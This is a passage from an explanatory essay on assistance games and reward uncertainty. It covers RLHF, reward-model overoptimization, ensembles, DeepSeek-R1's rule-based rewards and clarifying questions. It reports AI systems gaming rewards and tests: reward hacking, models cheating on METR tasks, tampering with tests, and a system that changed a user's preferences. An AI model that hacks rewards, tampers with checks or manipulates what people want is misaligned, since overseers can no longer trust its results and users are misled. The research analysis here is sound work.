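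The human data were limited too, since they came from five people who played 18 sessions in total. The assistant still helped 16 other people with houses it had never seen, so the human model must have captured something general about how people build. But these people all worked from a plan on the screen and had no reason to change their minds.

A more basic limit is that the reward was unknown only to the assistant. The designers sampled every training goal from their collection of houses, so the program could calculate the exact reward at each step and afterwards train the goal head on the true goal. To use the same method elsewhere, designers would need a large collection of realistic goals and a way to calculate the reward for each one. A block-by-block plan provides both for a Minecraft house. Nobody has a similar collection for everything people might want from a general assistant,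 and a goal outside the collection would cause the same problem as the hedgehog under the flowerbed.

### A guarantee for repeated games

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to come close to the best possible policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for a simpler game that the human and assistant play many times. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the resulting reward. Unlike the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, this assistant observes its reward, so it can learn by trial and error which responses to her actions work.

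Suppose the owner of the garden has six possible wishes, all equally likely, but can give only two signals. The robot has three routines. Routine A satisfies wishes 1, 2, 3 and 4, routine B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and routine C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. The pair has to decide which routine goes with each signal. If they start with A, the best single routine, they can satisfy only five wishes whichever routine they add, whereas B and C together satisfy all six.

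This is the maximum coverage problem. Adding the best routine at each stage satisfies at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the number of wishes that the best possible set of routines would satisfy. This holds because of diminishing returns: a new routine adds less when the existing ones already cover some of the same wishes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that assistance games of this kind also have diminishing returns, and they give efficient algorithms that approach 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

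The guaranteed value can be lower than what a robot gets by ignoring the human. In the office-supplies game, the best pair of policies is worth about 69.3 on average, and 63% of that is about 44, while a robot that ignores the human gets 51.5. The algorithms may do much better than their guarantee in practice. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary assistance problems are this difficult.

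The human also has to follow an algorithm. She works out a good joint plan from her past preferences and rarely changes it, so that the assistant has time to learn the best responses to each new plan. After T rounds, the average shortfall from the 63% level shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), or T^(−1/2) if the two agree in advance on a code for announcing new plans. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it, on a scale where the highest reward is 1.

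The guarantee requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, the average shortfall from the best pair may never shrink to zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant whose actions change what the person wants, such as the system that converted Bob. It also doesn't cover long tasks with a single goal, such as building a house, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave for future work.

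### When one action reveals the goal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for games that are easy to solve exactly. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. The target shape needs either two more blocks at the side or one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

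If the human wants the first shape, she has to place her block at the side. If she wants the second, either position is fine, so a robot that assumes she acts as if alone expects her to choose the side half the time. Let b be the probability that the robot initially gives to the first shape. When it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

P(first shape | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

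If b is 0.2, this is only one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape. If the human puts her block on top instead, the robot is certain she wants the second shape and completes it with a block at the side. So a human who wants the first shape can't get it, even if she never makes a mistake.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution adds one round of reasoning about each other. The human considers how this simple robot would respond. With b = 0.2 and moderate randomness in its choices, the robot would place its block at the side 34% of the time after seeing her block at the side, but on top only 12% of the time after seeing her block on top. If she wants the second shape, she does better to put her block on top, because the robot is then more likely to add the missing block. If she wants the first shape, she does better to put it at the side. A more sophisticated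 robot that expects her to reason this way can tell from her one action which shape she wants.

The signal does not lower her reward, because both positions were equally good for the second shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if every goal has its own signal and no signal lowers the best achievable reward. They prove that one round of this reasoning then gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game. Their algorithm checks the condition and finds the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. With 10 goals, 5 human actions and 5 robot actions, that product is 250. The algorithm requires as input the value each action would have if the robot knew the goal.

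Few large games will meet the condition. Every goal needs at least one human action of its own, so there can't be more goals than actions. The Minecraft game fails because it has about 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The office-supplies game also fails, because the human in it gives up some reward to send her signal.

The method also does worse if the human isn't signalling. Suppose b is 0.2 and correct, and she places her block as if she were alone. The sophisticated robot treats every block at the side as a request for the first shape, so when she wants the second, it is wrong half the time. The pair earns 1.2 on average, compared with 1.6 with the simple robot. If she does signal, the pair earns the maximum of 2 with the sophisticated robot.

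Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what the human does, so she has more control over the result even if its model of her is wrong. They call their robot "corrigible", meaning that she can steer it to any of the goals, whatever it believed at the start. This property is narrower than accepting shutdown because it covers only goals the robot already considers possible. They checked the method by calculation in the two-shape example, without human participants, so it remains open whether people would find these signals natural.

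### Conversations as assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to apply their approach to language models. The messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the human, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the human to give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the human hadn't noticed. This would avoid the need for a block-by-block plan, but the assistant would learn to satisfy the judge or the tests even where they are mistaken.

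*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a similar game for conversations. θ is the user's intent, written in ordinary language. The reward is the value of the final result given that intent, minus a penalty for the actions the user and the assistant take along the way. Either can end the conversation. The assistant can then use the garden robot's method to decide whether to ask a clarifying question.

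This approach, called REVOIR, also fixes a model of the user and treats the rest as a POMDP, so even an exact solution would be best only for the modelled user. A realistic user model is harder to build for conversation than for Minecraft, where a player can only move, place or break a block, or wait. A user in a conversation can type anything, including a request that none of the listed intents covers.

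## What the training of language models shows

To reward a language model's outputs during training, developers usually either fit a reward model to people's judgements or apply a fixed check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Either way, the training procedure receives one number for each output and treats it as exact, as in Russell and Norvig's standard model. Both kinds of reward have produced much better models but have also rewarded outputs that nobody wanted.

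### From comparisons to a reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3, a model that continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
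2. The contractors ranked between 4 and 9 of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings.
3. The researchers trained the model from step 1 by reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's score as the reward.

A ranking of 9 answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects each comparison to the scores r of the two answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x:

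P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

This is the Boltzmann-rational person from inverse reinforcement learning, choosing between two options with α = 1. She prefers an answer that scores 1 point higher 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher 95% of the time. The program fits the scores by minimising the average of −log P over the choices people made. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, −log P is 0.31, and if it scores 1 point lower, −log P is 1.31. P depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves P unchanged.

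In the last step, the program looks for a policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

where π₀ is the model from step 1. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model has drifted from the starting model, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and A scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A more than 99.99% of the time, even though people would prefer B in 27% of comparisons.

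The method worked well enough that the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the contractors agreed with one another in only about 73% of comparisons, and reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose data they had not been trained on. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

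### Freezing the reward, or continuing to ask

After fitting a reward model, developers usually hold it fixed while they train the language model. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat both steps, collecting new comparisons on the latest language model each time. In their own study, however, most comparisons came from models trained only by imitation.

An earlier version of the method collected human judgements throughout training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without access to the true reward. A person compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The program used these answers to update its reward estimate while the agent was still learning, and took new clips from the agent's latest behaviour. With 700 comparisons, this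 nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on the robot tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, with poor results. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. The early clips showed only how an untrained agent behaves, so the reward estimate was unreliable in the situations that a better agent reached.

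Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of the assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. But the agent didn't decide when to ask. A separate rule chose the pairs of clips on which three reward estimates disagreed most. The agent then maximised the average of the estimates as if it were the true reward. Choosing clips this way made the results worse on some tasks, and they suggest that it would be better to choose by the value of information.

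The Pong result therefore supports updating the reward during training, but it doesn't show that the agent itself has to be uncertain about the reward. Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward would have the same advantage over a frozen one.

### Training too hard on a learned reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the most influential measurements of what goes wrong with a frozen reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they fitted smaller proxy reward models to 90,000 of them. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

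They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The alternative was reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score R:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

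R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the drift penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from more answers than that makes the result worse by the gold standard. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

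Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The drift penalty stopped training earlier but did not give a higher gold score for the same amount of drift, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the reinforcement learning curve fitted them well.

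### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues discuss several reasons why a high proxy score can mislead, and two of them help show what uncertainty could contribute. One is noise. Suppose the proxy score s is the true reward plus a random error, both are normally distributed, and both average zero. The expected true reward of an answer with score s is then

s × (variance of the true reward) / (variance of the true reward + variance of the error)

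If the two variances are equal, an answer with a score of 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5. A system that corrected for this would assign a lower expected reward to its best answer but still choose it, because halving every score leaves the order unchanged.

The order of the answers can change if the reward model is less reliable for some than for others. Suppose the true reward has mean 0 and variance 1. A familiar answer with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.5 has an expected reward of about 1.3, while a strange answer with a score of 3 and an error variance of 5 has an expected reward of 0.5. A system that uses only the scores picks the strange answer. If it also accounts for the error variances, it picks the familiar one, even without being cautious, because that answer has the higher expected reward.

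The other reason is that optimisation produces answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep raising its score for length even after extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues think this is mainly why the gold score eventually falls, since the kind of noise in the example would only slow its rise.

If the developers retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons k times, at equal distances along the way, the reinforcement learning formula predicts a gain of β · d · log k in the final gold score, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. This assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left testing the prediction to future work.

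### How much the comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data as well as the amount of optimisation. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the starting model satisfies

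gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the proportion of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. More data helps only slowly. If 2pM rises from a thousand to a million, the limit rises by about 41%.

They tested the square-root-of-logarithm relationship with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

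The limit applies however a system uses the comparisons, so even a system that tracked its uncertainty perfectly couldn't exceed it. But the proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs to compare knows nothing about the rewards, so it doesn't cover a system that chooses each question based on earlier answers, or one that asks the user about the task at hand. Uncertainty could still help a system that has reached the limit if the system can ask these kinds of questions.

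### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can estimate how unsure a reward model is by training several and comparing their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons from different random starting points. They combined the scores in three ways: by taking the mean, by taking the lowest score, and by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose two answers receive these scores:

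| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |

The mean favours B, because one model gives it a very high score. The other two rules favour A.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao's set-up, with a gold reward model in place of people, but in some tests they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-n sampling, all three rules improved the final gold score by about 30% with correct labels and by up to about 75% with mislabelled ones. With mislabelled comparisons, the gold score still eventually fell when the mean rule was used, but not when either cautious rule was used. In reinforcement learning, preventing this decline with the cautious rules also required a small drift penalty. With a single reward model,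 it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with comparisons made by people. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about answers from a language model optimised against one of them. Reward models that had been pretrained separately on general text disagreed most, and groups of five such models also worked best. In a test on summaries with best-of-n sampling, the chosen summaries beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared pretraining, and 90% with five that didn't.

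Those two ensemble figures are for the plain mean, which usually did as well as the cautious rules, or nearly as well. Much of the benefit in this study therefore seems to come from a better estimate of the reward rather than from caution where the estimate is uncertain. Coste's results with mislabelled comparisons are stronger evidence for caution, because the mean failed there and the cautious rules did not.

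Ensembles also failed when all their members made the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual accuracy made them shorter and led them to leave out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims contains fewer errors. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these changes, so disagreement between them could not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can all extend a pattern in the same wrong direction on outputs far from their training data.

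The robot that watered cacti made a similar error. Uncertainty about the reward protects a system from taking a bad action only if the action is bad under at least one of the reward functions the system considers possible.

### Reward models that represent uncertainty

Researchers have since tried to build uncertainty into the reward model itself. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward for an answer as a probability distribution. They show that the rules for combining an ensemble all follow from one formula, whose cautious version is

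−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

A smaller β means more caution. The result approaches the lowest possible reward as β approaches zero and the mean as β grows. For intermediate values, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule in the table.

This approximation can be very inaccurate. For answer B, the full formula gives 1.2 when β is 1 and 2.2 when β is 10, so B ranks below A in the first case and above it in the second. The variance rule that corresponds to β = 1 gives −2.5, lower than the score from any of the five reward models. A developer who uses this rule may penalise disagreement far more than the worst case would justify.

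Other recent methods differ in where the uncertainty comes from and what they do with it:

- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates a range for each score and gives unreliable scores less influence on training. It reports less reward hacking and better-calibrated reward models on three sets of preference data.
- Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, target features such as length and style that raise a score without making an answer better. They report less over-optimisation and more robust results on unfamiliar data.
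- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards when either the reward model or the human raters are unsure. It reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in simple grid worlds, not in language models.

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, also describes Bayesian reward models, which learn a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single best set. *RewardUQ* (2026) offers a common framework for comparing how well the many different designs of reward model estimate their uncertainty.

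These methods apply the idea behind risk-averse planning during training. They change the reward that the language model trains on, but the finished language model does not contain the uncertainty estimate, which stays in the reward model. Nothing in this procedure gives the finished model a reason to ask a question or accept correction, as Russell wants uncertainty to do.

### Rewards from a fixed check

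For some tasks, developers can avoid a learned reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, to reason about mathematics, programming and logic. DeepSeek rewarded the model based on a program that compared its final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or ran its code against a set of tests. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek used no human examples of reasoning and did not reward any particular way of solving a problem.

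The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The program then compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. When all 16 are right or all are wrong, the question provides no information about which answers to favour.

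R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also reasoned at greater length, and it more often checked its work and tried other approaches.

DeepSeek says it did not use neural reward models on these tasks because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. It did use them for general requests when training the full R1 model, because no simple check can determine whether an essay is helpful. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by its own earlier language model. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, since longer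 training on them could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, says that this stage was feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning more solid.

This is the best evidence for known rewards. Where a check comes close to what people want, developers can train against it for thousands of steps and keep getting better results. But DeepSeek compared a fixed check with a learned reward that it also treated as exact during training. The comparison shows that a bad estimate of the reward is worse than a good check, but it doesn't test a system that accounts for its own uncertainty.

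R1-Zero's check also did not cover readability. The model occasionally mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning, which made it hard to read, but it lost no reward for this as long as the answer was right. In the full R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. Performance fell slightly, but DeepSeek kept the new reward because people prefer text they can read. The designers noticed a preference missing from the reward and corrected the reward by hand, as Sutton and Barto say designers usually do.

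### When the check is wrong

A check can also reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems with tests that judge whether a solution is correct. In February 2026, The Decoder reported, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, about 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Using such tests as a training reward would teach a model to avoid some correct programs.

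Tests can also pass work that should fail. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In a June 2026 post, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR does not consider these figures robust, but the gap shows how much a score can depend on whether anyone checks how the model passed.

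Both examples come from measuring models, not training them, but developers use the same kind of test for both. The examples are direct evidence only about faulty rewards, but they relate to uncertainty in the same way as the button marked "bad". A system whose only goal is to pass a test can gain by tampering with it, but a system that treats the test as evidence of what the programmer wants gains nothing by doing so.

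### Asking the user

Uncertainty about the reward is most clearly useful in a conversation, where the assistant can ask questions. Suppose a user wants a summary of a medical report but doesn't say whether it is for a doctor or a patient. As with the garden robot, asking is worthwhile if the improvement in the summary outweighs the user's trouble in answering.

The RLHF procedure that Ouyang's team used gave the model no such reason to ask. Each training episode ended after a single answer, so a question could never lead to a better summary. The reward for asking was the reward model's score for the question itself, and if a plausible guess scored higher, training favoured guessing. The researchers also told contractors to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which removed many of the cases where a question would have been best.

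Later researchers have trained models over whole conversations. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes one method that simulates conversations with artificial users, scores each possible question by how accurate the final answer is, and trains the model to ask only when a question is needed. Google researchers Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) used a different approach in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*. They start with a complete profile of a user's preferences, generate questions that the profile answers, and then remove the answers one at a time. The model learns to ask the questions that restore the missing parts. They report that it became significantly better at drawing out preferences, moving from general questions to specific ones.

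*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tests how much clarifying questions help. The researchers delete details from a request, and a simulated user who knows the full version answers the model's questions. Training recovered more of the lost value under every rule for asking that they tried, and brought the final text or image closer to what the full request described. This is evidence about uncertainty itself, because the goal stays the same throughout and the improvement comes from what the model finds out about it.

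The trained models were worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When they could choose how many to ask, they asked too few and did less well than a fixed rule that based the number of questions on the number of deleted details. The rule had an unfair advantage, since a real assistant wouldn't have that number. Even so, the models missed useful information, much like an agent that stops too soon because it considers only the value of the next observation.

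Stopping early might make sense if users dislike questions, but the experiment provides little evidence on this. Training with impatient simulated users gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were also impatient. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* offers only initial speculation about how much time and effort the questions would demand of real people. Ratings like those in *CollabLLM* (2025) can measure whether a question was worth the interruption. In its study, people rated a writing assistant from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges. The scale gives high scores for follow-up questions that move the document forward and low scores if the user has to keep clarifying the same request.

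Despite this work, *Let Me Clarify* says that clarifying behaviour is still rare in practice. Most of the research concerns requests for information, where the user has a definite question in mind. The simulated users also have a complete request or profile for the model to recover, just as AssistanceZero's training relied on complete house plans. But a real user who asks for a relaxing film may work out what counts as relaxing only while answering the assistant's questions.
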